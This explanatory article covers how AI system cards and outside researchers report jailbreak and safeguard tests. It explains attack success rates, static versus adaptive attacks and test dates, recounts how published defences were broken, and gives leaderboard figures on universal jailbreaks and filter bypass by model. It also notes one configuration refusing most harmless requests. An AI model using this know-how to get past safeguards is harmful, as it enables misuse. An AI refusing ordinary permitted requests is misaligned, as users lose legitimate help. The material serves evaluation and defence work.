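# How AI model documentation reports the attacks safeguards were tested against, and when

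## Model documentation, safeguards and security claims

Model documentation is the set of documents that a developer publishes to explain what an artificial intelligence (AI) model is for, how the developer tested it and where it fails. The two main forms are the model card, which describes a model by itself, and the system card, which also describes the product and the protections around the model. Cards for the most capable language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often also cover safeguards, which are measures meant to stop users from obtaining harmful help, for instance with making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. A security claim is a statement about how well the safeguards resist people who deliberately try to get round them. Such claims are harder to interpret than they look, partly because researchers designed the card format for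 a different kind of test.

### From the model card to the system card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record. They were mainly worried that models make more errors for some groups than for others. Commercial face recognition systems had failed on darker-skinned women, and people found out only once the systems were in use. The proposed card therefore reports test results by group, along with the model's intended uses, date and version. One worked example covers a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with each release.

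The model card template from Mitchell and colleagues has a field for the date of the model but not for the date of the test. The missing date hardly matters for a smile detector, one of their examples, because running the same photographs through the same model a year later should give about the same error rates. It matters more for deliberate attacks because attackers learn. A model that withstood every known attack in March may fail in May against one that appeared in April. Mitchell and colleagues did not present the card as a security report. They listed "adversarial testing" as a separate tool and warned that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

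The FactSheet, another early format, came closer to documenting how safeguards were tested against attacks. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of documentation formats, groups FactSheets with system-level documents because they cover an AI system's safety and security as well as its accuracy. Partnership on AI's *3.4.2.3 Evaluation*, a guidance page from a non-profit coalition, reproduces some of the FactSheet questions, including whether anyone checked the service for robustness against adversarial attacks and when the developer last updated the models. A supplier could answer the first with just "yes". In its own advice, the coalition goes further by asking for commentary on the system's vulnerability to adversarial inputs and on the mitigations in place, but it cautions that this information is sensitive.

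Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) made a clear case for documenting whole systems and introduced a pilot card for the ranking of Instagram's feed. Meta pointed out that the same image classifier can be part of a tool that flags harmful content or one that recommends posts, so a description of the classifier alone is not enough to know what happens to a user. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea that risk arises at the level of the system.

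OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used the format for its generative models. In a footnote to its *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, the company credits model cards and system cards, and it counts use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as part of the system. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, on an image generator, likewise separates changes inside the model from the refusals and prompt filters around it.

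Developers have never settled on one name for model documentation. According to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic (the developer of Claude) publish system cards, Google mostly publishes model cards alongside separate safety documents, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that serve a similar purpose. The length of these documents has also changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the company's current flagship model, has more than fifty figures.

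### Who reads the cards

Mitchell and colleagues' intended readers were software developers choosing a model to build on, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people affected by a model's output who may want a remedy. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, of the software company Red Hat, describe the corporate reader in more detail. A buyer uses the evaluation results to decide where a human must still check the output, and the stated limitations to decide which extra protections to add. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds investors and insurers to these readers.

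These readers need different things from a security claim. An insurer pricing the risk of misuse cares about the whole system as the public uses it. A company that builds a product on the model may not get every filter in the developer's own app, so it needs to know which protections were on during the test. A regulator may want to compare two developers, and in some places can now demand parts of this information by law. All three need to know the precise conditions of an evaluation, but according to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely gives them.

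### The layers of a safeguarded system

The innermost safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples until it declines certain requests. The resulting behaviour is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Input and output filters are separate programs, usually smaller models, that examine what the user sends and what the main model is about to return. According to OpenAI, a fast classifier for GPT-6 Astra first checks whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model determines whether the answer falls into a forbidden category and blocks it if so. For some higher-risk uses, further classifiers track patterns in the main model's internal activity and can pause an answer midway for a check.

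The outermost layer applies to accounts rather than single answers. A user can split a harmful project into steps that each look harmless and spread them over many sessions, and a filter that checks one message at a time will tend to miss this. OpenAI therefore reviews accounts that pass certain risk thresholds and may restrict, suspend or ban them.

A test result applies to the layers that were active during the test. For the jailbreak section of the Astra card, OpenAI tested the model without its production safeguards, and noted that the classifiers make attacks much harder in practice. In a later section, the company reports attacks on the model and its safeguards together. Both sets of results are relevant to whether Astra is "robust", and neither can replace the other.

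The outer layers can also change while the model's name stays the same. A developer can retrain a filter, move its threshold or exempt a group of customers without changing the weights. The Astra card describes one such case, Daybreak Blue, an access tier for vetted security defenders. OpenAI tested whether Astra could write proof-of-concept exploits, which are code that demonstrates that a software flaw is usable. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. On simulated attacks of the kind defenders commission to test their own networks and software, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. These are not attack results, because OpenAI intends to give this help, but they show how much behaviour under one model name depends on the configuration.

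A developer can also tighten its settings. For accounts it considers higher-risk, OpenAI switches on a stricter refusal boundary that it trained into the model itself, so even the model's own refusals can vary between accounts. OpenAI also says that its enforcement thresholds differ between products and will keep changing. Brundage and colleagues estimate that changes like these can make an accurate audit finding about an AI system misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

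### The vocabulary of attacks

Six terms recur in security claims. The examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak | An input or series of inputs that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block | A chatbot declines a request for help with a nerve agent, then gives the help after a differently constructed message |
| Universal jailbreak | One method that works across most harmful requests in a domain | The same method gets answers to 45 of 50 forbidden chemistry questions |
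| Attack success rate | Successful attempts divided by all attempts, under a stated rule for success | 12 successes in 400 attempts give a rate of 3% |
| Static attack | An attack fixed in advance, which does not change in response to the target | A tester runs the same 500 saved prompts against two models |
| Adaptive attack | An attack revised in the light of how the target or its defence responds | A tester studies each refusal before writing the next message |
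| Red-teaming | An organised search for flaws by people or programs in the role of attacker | A developer gives outside specialists two weeks to try to obtain forbidden help |

Most of these terms depend on a choice that isn't clear from the term alone. For example, each study sets its own threshold for calling an attack "universal", so an attack that works on 45 of 50 questions might qualify in one study but not in another.

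The attack success rate depends on what counts as success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every answer other than a refusal counts as a successful attack, the success rates are 8.5% and 41%. But an answer can be evasive, wrong or useless without being a refusal. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested both models' biological safeguards, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's answers other than refusals varied substantively in risk. A stricter definition of success would give lower rates from the same transcripts.

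The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 3%, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 78% chance of getting through. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a low success rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of eventual failure. OpenAI accounts for this in its test with adaptive attackers by passing the model at a budget of *n* attempts only if all *n* attacks fail.

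Static attacks make models easy to compare because every model faces the same prompts. But a developer can train a model against those prompts, or against the program that wrote them. To check for this, OpenAI used an attacker program that it had kept out of training to write half the prompts in each of Astra's static tests. Adaptive attacks are closer to what a determined person would do, but their results depend on the attacker's skill and patience.

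"Red-teaming" may be the loosest term of all, since a company could use it even for an afternoon of testing by two employees. For GPT-4, OpenAI used it informally for several kinds of probing by more than 50 outside experts, and said it was looking for clearer terminology to avoid false assurances. For Astra, OpenAI estimates that one measured part of its automated red-teaming used 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Four private organisations also attacked the safeguards.

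### An example: "the model is robust to known jailbreaks"

A model card might contain a claim such as "The model is robust to known jailbreaks" (an invented example). A reader could not repeat the test or say what would prove the claim wrong, though it sounds like a finding.

A "known" jailbreak could be known to the public, to the developer's own staff or to a contractor with a private collection, and the choice affects the result. OpenAI uses the phrase "known jailbreaks" for Astra's static test and explains that attacker programs wrote the prompts under instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models. As OpenAI notes, older models do worse on prompts written to defeat them. Some of the gap between Astra and its predecessors on this test therefore comes from how the company chose the prompts, but it is hard to tell how much.

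"Robust" is reported without a number or any measure of the attackers' effort. It could describe zero successes in 20 attempts by a novice or zero successes in months of work by specialists. Much of OpenAI's internal red team could see Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces before answering) and the internal safeguard policies, which makes weaknesses easier to find. Failing to break the model with that access is better evidence of robustness than failing through the ordinary app.

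In model documentation, "the model" could mean any of several versions, and the phrase doesn't specify whether the filters were on. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI deliberately discusses two versions, an early one with few mitigations and the one it launched, and finds the launched version much safer in most cases.

Real claims can be nearly as short. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra launched, describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol". This is more informative than the invented sentence because it names a comparison, and the passage also mentions offline tests and internal and external jailbreak testing. It still gives no rate, number of attempts or test date. A summary has to be short, so it is fairer to check whether the full card supplies these details. Reporting standards list more details that should be included, but readers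 most easily get the date wrong because there are four different dates.

### Four dates

The following timeline is invented.

| Date | What it tells the reader | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date of the model snapshot | Which exact version of the model the testers attacked | 2 March |
| Date of the safeguard configuration | Which filters, thresholds and account rules were active | 9 March |
| Test window | The first and last days of testing, and so which attacks could have been tried | 10–21 March |
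| Publication date | When the developer released the document | 15 April |

Suppose that testers find a gap in a filter and finish their work on 21 March. The developer retrains the filter on 1 April to close the gap and dates the card 15 April. On 1 May someone posts a new jailbreak online. The test results describe the old filter, but a buyer who reads the card in June may well assume that they describe the product as it stood on 15 April. The new filter is probably better because it closes the gap, though it could have opened another. Nobody has tested either filter against the May jailbreak.

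The GPT-4 card shows how far apart such dates can be. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month. Those experts tested early versions and precursors of the launch version. OpenAI dates its internal adversarial testing of the launch version to 10 March 2023, and it published the card later that month. The experts' work was useful because it informed later versions, but it did not test them, so crediting the launched model with months of expert attack confuses two test periods and at least two snapshots.

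Safeguard configurations are harder to identify because testing changes them. During its work on Astra, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits, added mitigations and continued testing. Each such change creates a configuration that the earlier attacks were not run against. The model version can also change while the name stays the same. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions and may differ from those published at launch. Two cards can therefore give different scores for "GPT-5.6 Sol" and both be correct.

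Model documentation also carries more publication dates than it used to. In 2022 Meta suggested stamping system cards with the date of their last update, and the Astra card now has a dated log of changes. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026 and logged six changes on three later days that month, including a correction to health benchmark scores and an appendix on a new product built on Astra. None of the six entries mentions the jailbreak tests of Astra, so readers can use a log date such as 29 September to tell when OpenAI edited the card, but not when anyone last attacked the model.

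## Why a safeguard test supports only a limited and dated claim

A safeguard test supports the claim that attack set *A*, run with budget *B* on system *S* during period *T*, succeeded at rate *R*. Suppose testers send 400 saved prompts, once each, to a model snapshot of 2 March running behind the filters of 9 March. The test runs from 10 to 21 March, and 12 prompts succeed. *A* is the 400 prompts, *B* is one attempt per prompt, *S* is the snapshot with its filters, *T* is the twelve days of testing and *R* is 3%. Another tester with the same access could repeat the test to check the rate.

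The claim that no attack works on a system covers every attack anyone could try, including those nobody has thought of yet, while a test covers only the attacks in it. Failed attacks therefore can't prove the claim, however many there are, though a single successful one would refute it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this as an asymmetry between an attacker, who has to find one way through, and a defender, who has to show that there is none.

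Predictions of failure have a similar problem. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that nobody can disprove a prediction that a system will be broken unless it has a time limit, because the break may not have happened yet. For example, the prediction that someone will jailbreak a model can be proved false only if it includes a deadline, such as "by June". Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't show whether the password is secure. Dates are therefore useful for checking the claims of careless critics as well as those of careless developers.

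A claim also needs to specify the kind of attacker it covers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, a claim is often either impossible to disprove or trivially false, since an attacker who can rewrite the model's weights will always win. They advise developers to assume, as cryptographers do, that attackers know how the defence works, and to keep secret only small things that are easy to replace, such as keys. A successful attack outside the threat model is worth knowing about, but it does not refute the original claim.

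*Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophy of science to suggest that researchers should treat a security claim like a scientific theory and revise it whenever someone finds a counterexample. This only works if the claim is specific enough for a counterexample to count against it.

### What zero successes rule out

Zero successes may look like good evidence that no attack works. Medical researchers face the same question when none of the patients in a small trial suffers a side effect, and Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact answer. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all pass without an event is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

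*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 1,000 trials, the bound is about 0.3%. For samples larger than 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends a shortcut called the "rule of three", which is to divide three by the number of trials.

Suppose there are 100 million ways to phrase a forbidden request, and testers try a random sample of them and none works.

| Random trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Working variants this allows among 100 million |
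| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.9% | About 14 million |
| 100 | 3.0% | About 3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | About 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 30,000 |

The bound is an upper limit, so the true number of working variants could be zero. But if there were 300,000, a second team drawing 1,000 new prompts would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number of possible messages to a chatbot is also far larger than 100 million.

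The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If the 1,000 prompts are 50 ideas reworded 20 times each, the test may be closer to 50 trials, with a bound of 5.8%. The formula also assumes that the testers recognise every successful attack. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies when a program grades the model's answers, because it may overlook dangerous ones.

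A bigger problem is that attackers choose their prompts deliberately. They decide where to start, look at the response and try variations on whatever came closest to working. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, but someone deliberately looking for one may find it. Attackers can then reuse the prompt and share it with others. The 0.3% bound describes prompts drawn the way the testers drew theirs, so it doesn't limit how often a chosen attack succeeds or measure how long it takes to find one.

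### What happened to published defences

Researchers who study image classifiers learned over several years that testing a defense supports only a limited and dated claim. An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Attackers usually find the alteration using the gradient, a calculation that shows which small changes to the pixels will increase the model's error the most.

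Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that were supposed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, so standard attacks that follow the gradient failed even though images that could fool the model still existed. Athalye and colleagues worked around this and defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, under the threat models in the original papers.

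They also attacked adversarial training, a defence in which the developer trains the model on adversarial examples. Their attacks sometimes succeeded, but this did not contradict the original claims, which included a number and allowed for some successful attacks.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test is faulty. For instance, an attacker who may alter an image without limit should always succeed. If the success rate stays below 100%, the attack is working badly, and its failures with smaller alterations are weak evidence that the defence works.

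A year later, Carlini and colleagues turned such lessons into a checklist. They wrote that testing a defence with attacks not adapted to it is "of very limited utility", and warned that people who have worked hard on a defence find it easy to believe that it works. They expected to revise the checklist, so they gave it a "last update" date.

Many researchers seemed to follow the advice. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences whose creators tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then selected thirteen recent defences and circumvented every one. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they reported on all of their initial choices.

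The original tests had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that earlier attack papers were partly to blame, because they tended to show only the final successful attack, not how the researchers found it or which attempts failed. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated. A reader who sees the word "adaptive" in a system card therefore still doesn't know how much the testers changed their attacks or how long they kept trying.

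In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences meant to protect language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as an email). Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues exceeded 90% against most of the defences. For two defences, the rate was as low as 1% with a benchmark's static attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones. For a third defence, it rose from 2% to 96%.

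The results also depended on the threat model. Against one defence, the automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. In a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The humans had the advantage of numbers, with more than 500 people in the competition.

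These rates don't carry over directly to a commercial chatbot. Nasr and colleagues mostly attacked research defences one at a time, and none of the twelve was a system for monitoring and banning accounts. They gave the attackers plenty of computing power and, for some filters, the filter's confidence score. Still, the gap between static and adaptive results shows that a near-zero static rate was very little evidence of how these defences would do against someone trying to beat them. Nasr and colleagues write that an empirical test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

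### Three ways a claim ages

A safeguard test becomes dated because attacks improve while the system stays the same. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review by an independent researcher, reports that two researchers ran a stronger, standardised set of attacks on more than 50 defended image models. Measured robustness fell in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points, because the first tests had overstated how robust the models were. New attacks can lower the measured robustness of an unchanged system but not raise it, since attackers can still use the old methods.

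**The model changes.** Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, note that fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can weaken a model's safeguards. They recommend safety regression tests, in which a developer repeats earlier tests to check that an update has not broken anything. Further training can also strengthen safeguards, as OpenAI found with GPT-4. An old result may therefore overstate or understate how well the current model's safeguards work, and finding out which requires repeated tests of the same product.

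**The safeguards change.** In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of filter affects the success of attacks. They sent harmful requests as images to a model that anyone can download and run. Without a filter, 60% of the attacks succeeded. With a filter that could read images, 2% did. With two text-only filters, the figures were 59% and 61%. Swapping one of these filters for another could therefore raise or lower the success rate by almost 60 percentage points without any change to the model.

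Adding a safeguard can make a system less robust. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combining a new method with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. They tested image classifiers, so the finding shows that the problem is possible for chatbots, but not that it is common. Herley describes a related bias. No observation can show that a safeguard was unnecessary, so developers rarely get a reason to remove one, while a successful attack can give them a reason to add more. After adding or removing a safeguard, the developer needs a new test to know whether the old rate still holds.

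### How test settings change the measured benefit

The result can also depend on how the testers set up the experiment, even when the attacks and safeguards stay the same. Zhang and colleagues asked how many of a protected system's refusals come from its guardrail, a filter that screens each request before it reaches the model. If the guardrail classifies a request as unsafe, it returns a fixed refusal message and the model never answers. Zhang and colleagues could therefore search for that exact message to count the guardrail's refusals separately from the model's own.

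The test covered one text-only guardrail with two models, using 100 harmful prompts in each condition. The attacker disguised the request in two of the settings below.

| What the guardrail received | Refusals by the guardrail | Refusals by the model | Guardrail's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
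| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The setting in the last row can easily occur in a test, since benchmark files may store the plain and disguised versions of a request side by side, but it cannot occur in real use, where an attacker sends only the disguised version. Attacks succeeded 1% of the time in that setting, compared with 25–48% when the guardrail read what the attacker had sent. A results table that named only the guardrail and the model would not show which setting the testers had used.

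Zhang and colleagues found an even larger effect for a different defence, which describes an attached image in words and uses the description to check and rewrite the answer. In its best measured result, the defence cut attack success by 63 points. When it was given only what an attacker would really send, the drop was 3 points and no longer statistically significant.

They had collected those two figures on different days, and their measurements drifted by up to 10 points between rounds of data collection. So they reran four comparisons, including this one, with both settings in the same round. The unrealistic setting still exaggerated the benefit by 23 to 49 points, so drift cannot explain most of the gap. Drift of that size is also a problem for dated claims. If a developer reports that attack success fell by 4 points between March and June, the safeguards may not have improved at all.

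Not every defence depended on the setting. One that rewords the input several times cut one attack's success rate from 57% to 2% in either setting. A system can also score well by refusing almost everything. On Google's Gemini models, the setup with the best safety score refused 74–100% of comparable harmless requests. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the same setup's refusal rate for ordinary users.

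The study is small, and Zhang and colleagues warn against applying its exact percentages elsewhere. They looked for the same flaw in other published test code and found conditions that could cause it, but they didn't find any other published results it had inflated. The study is good evidence that the test setup can create most of a defence's apparent benefit, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

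### What formal guarantees cover

A mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only as far as its assumptions hold. *The HACMS program*, a paper on using proofs to eliminate software bugs, discusses CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) with a proof that its translations are correct. In 2011 the researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various compilers, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the proof's description of the hardware. Testing the part that the proof did cover for about six years of processor time revealed none of the errors that Regehr had found in every other compiler.

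Security proofs also need assumptions about the attacker. *Status Report on the First Round*, which covers the competition to choose a US encryption standard, describes DFC, a candidate that came with "provable" security. The proof covered some forms of attack under one mathematical model. Other researchers then applied attacks from outside that model to reduced versions of DFC. DFC's designers acknowledged the limit but argued that the proof still added value.

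A certified defence for an image classifier typically guarantees that no alteration below a set size will change the label the classifier gives a particular image. This removes the need to list attacks, but only for alterations below that size. Carlini and colleagues consider such size limits useful for research but a poor match for real threats. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites a published method for attacking certified defences. Talluri also mentions a project that found bugs in three established programs for checking the guarantees.

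A similar proof for a chatbot would need a formal definition of "harmful help" and of the inputs it covers. Limiting the size of changes to the input is little use for text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request. A proof could still cover narrower parts of the system, for example by showing that every answer passes through the filter before reaching the user. That would not show that the filter judges answers correctly, and the developer would have to recheck the proof after changing the code.

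### What an old result is still worth

Even a result that becomes outdated within weeks is worth publishing, because it is evidence of how much effort an attack took at the time. *Conference Report*, on a 1996 meeting about computer assurance, describes an experiment in which researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden tried to measure security by the effort needed to break in. They had students attack a computer system, and the expected time to a breach was about four hours. The figure was specific to that system and those students, but it would still have helped someone decide what to store on that system.

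A safeguard test can help estimate how much work an attack takes. Suppose specialists find a universal jailbreak in March after 200 hours of work. At that time, people with their skills and access needed at most about 200 hours to find one. If the specialists instead find nothing in 200 hours, finding one would probably have taken them longer, though they may just have been unlucky.

The jailbreak will keep working as long as the model and its safeguards stay the same, and it takes less effort once other people can copy it. The failed search, however, becomes less informative as new methods appear, because nobody knows whether the same specialists would have succeeded with the tools available in May.

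The effort an attack takes matters because many attackers give up early. Nasr and colleagues set out to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, so their success rates don't show how many casual attackers the defences would have stopped. They still consider filters useful for blocking some unsophisticated attacks.

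## Repeated tests of released models

Anyone with an account can attack a released model. Outside researchers can run the same attacks on several companies' products, or on one product before and after an update, without waiting for a developer to publish anything. Their results help check system cards. However, research groups try different attacks and define success differently, so two sound tests of the same model can give very different numbers.

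### The same attacks on four models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, looked for universal jailbreaks in the flagship models of four developers. The tests covered five kinds of harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*).

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. The techniques allow more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

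The attacks were screened in three stages, because trying all 1,500 with all 360 harmful requests on four models would have taken more than two million prompts. An attack first had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. Attacks that passed both stages were tried on all 72 requests in the domain, and those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal.

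| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

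On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks worked in at least one domain. The expert did better than chance mostly by choosing techniques that tend to work. Both sets of attacks worked best against the same models in the same domains, which suggests that expertise made existing weaknesses easier to exploit rather than uncovering new ones.

The jailbreaks made a difference, since the models rarely gave harmful help without them. When Timm and colleagues sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once on 15 of them, and the other three models each did so on at most one.

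In the same baseline test, some systems blocked requests before the main model wrote anything, which may partly explain why the models differed. Fable 5's safeguards did this to every plain request in all five domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro's blocked nearly all the biological requests and none of the cyber ones, and Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for Gemini in cyber but none in biology. Early blocking can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked under 3% of the plain chemical requests this way, yet no attack was universal in that domain either.

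### Which week, and under which settings

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the tests as run "under identical conditions", but the technical report shows several differences. Timm and colleagues date their headline results to the week of 13 July 2026, but they tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June. They capped answers at 8,192 tokens (word fragments) for Gemini, 30,000 for Grok 4.5, and 128,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They also ran the first stage at a medium reasoning level for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and at a high level for Gemini and Grok.

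None of this is likely to explain a gap of 63 to zero. Fewer than one answer in a thousand may have hit the lower cap, and more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the medium setting should have made the two strongest models look worse. But a reader who relied on the launch post would assign Gemini the wrong test window. The technical report illustrates why the window should be given for each model.

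### What the counts and costs leave out

Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what they spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. Many of those jailbreaks share techniques, and an attacker needs only one, so the team also estimated the cost for someone who tests attacks one at a time and stops at the first reliable one. Depending on the domain, that cost was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where the team found no such attack for either model.

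Both estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues therefore use the figures to rank models, not to estimate what a criminal would pay. Changing the assumptions changed the dollar amounts considerably but never the ranking.

The $14,200 figure is a lower bound on the average cost of random search with this toolkit, calculated with the rule of three because there were no successes. Another method could cost less. The bound for biology is the same for all four models, including Grok 4.5. The launch post reports that an attack costing $58 to develop got harmful answers from Grok 4.5 in all five domains. That is hard to reconcile with the technical report, which lists no universal biological jailbreak for that model.

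The grading also affects the number of successful attacks counted. An answer counted as a success only if all three automated graders agreed that it was one. Timm and colleagues compared the graders with human labels on 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

That miss rate matters because the threshold for a universal attack is 75%. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked every time would score about 76% and barely qualify. In biology, where the graders missed a third of the successes, it would score about 67% and not qualify. The misses can't have been spread quite so evenly, because ten expert attacks passed the biology threshold on an earlier Grok model. Still, the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, and the zeros in biology are weaker evidence than they look.

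The findings of zero successful attacks on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol seem more reliable. Human reviewers checked 200 answers from two earlier models by the same developers, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful attack that the graders had missed.

### From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5

FAR.AI also tested Grok 4.3, in the week of 29 June, so the two versions can be compared under the same 1,500 attacks. The expert attacks included ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Timm and colleagues found at least about as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, and random search found more of them overall.

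Calling Grok 4.5 "more robust" than Grok 4.3 would therefore be accurate for biology but misleading for the other four domains. A single average across all five would have hidden the improvement in biology.

It's less clear why biology improved. SpaceXAI may have added or retrained a biological filter, which would fit the fact that more than 80% of plain biological requests were blocked before Grok 4.5 could answer. The company may also have changed the model's training. The grading problem in biology could account for part of the drop too, if Grok 4.5's answers were harder for the graders to recognise as harmful. FAR.AI could see only inputs and outputs, so its tests can't separate these possibilities.

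In June, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and tests of their successors also found none. Robustness may still have changed between versions, because a test that finds no jailbreaks in either one can't detect an improvement and would miss a modest decline.

### Leaving out adaptive attacks

All 1,500 attacks were static. Some included a second message, but it was the same whatever the model had answered. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search for a weakness by repeatedly querying the target, because running such a search for every attack and request would have cost too much.

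They also acknowledge that adaptive methods can work particularly well against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. Leaving out adaptive attacks therefore matters most for the two models that scored zero, and least for Grok 4.5, which static attacks had already broken hundreds of times. As with the research defences that adaptive attacks broke, a zero from static attacks alone is weak evidence of robustness, though it shows that attackers who reuse and combine public techniques will probably have to work harder.

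In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco, which sells networking and security products, tested 15 closed models (models whose weights the developer keeps private). Its researchers sent each model single prompts and also held conversations in which the attacker responded to refusals by rephrasing, adding context or escalating. The tests show how much the choice between these two methods can matter for commercial models.

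Single-prompt attacks succeeded at similar rates against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%). In adaptive conversations, the rates rose to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68% for GPT-5.4. A buyer who saw only the single-prompt results would have missed this difference.

Attacks did not always succeed more often in conversations than with single prompts. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high attack success rate for single prompts but the lowest of all 15 models in conversations, at about 8%. An adaptive attacker could always begin with the prompt that works on its own, so a lower rate in conversations suggests that the gap between Cisco's two tests reflects more than whether the attacker adapted.

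Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, runs a public tracker of model risks. In its tests, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

### Three Claude models in a row

Another team tested successive models from one developer. It published results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and added Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, in September.

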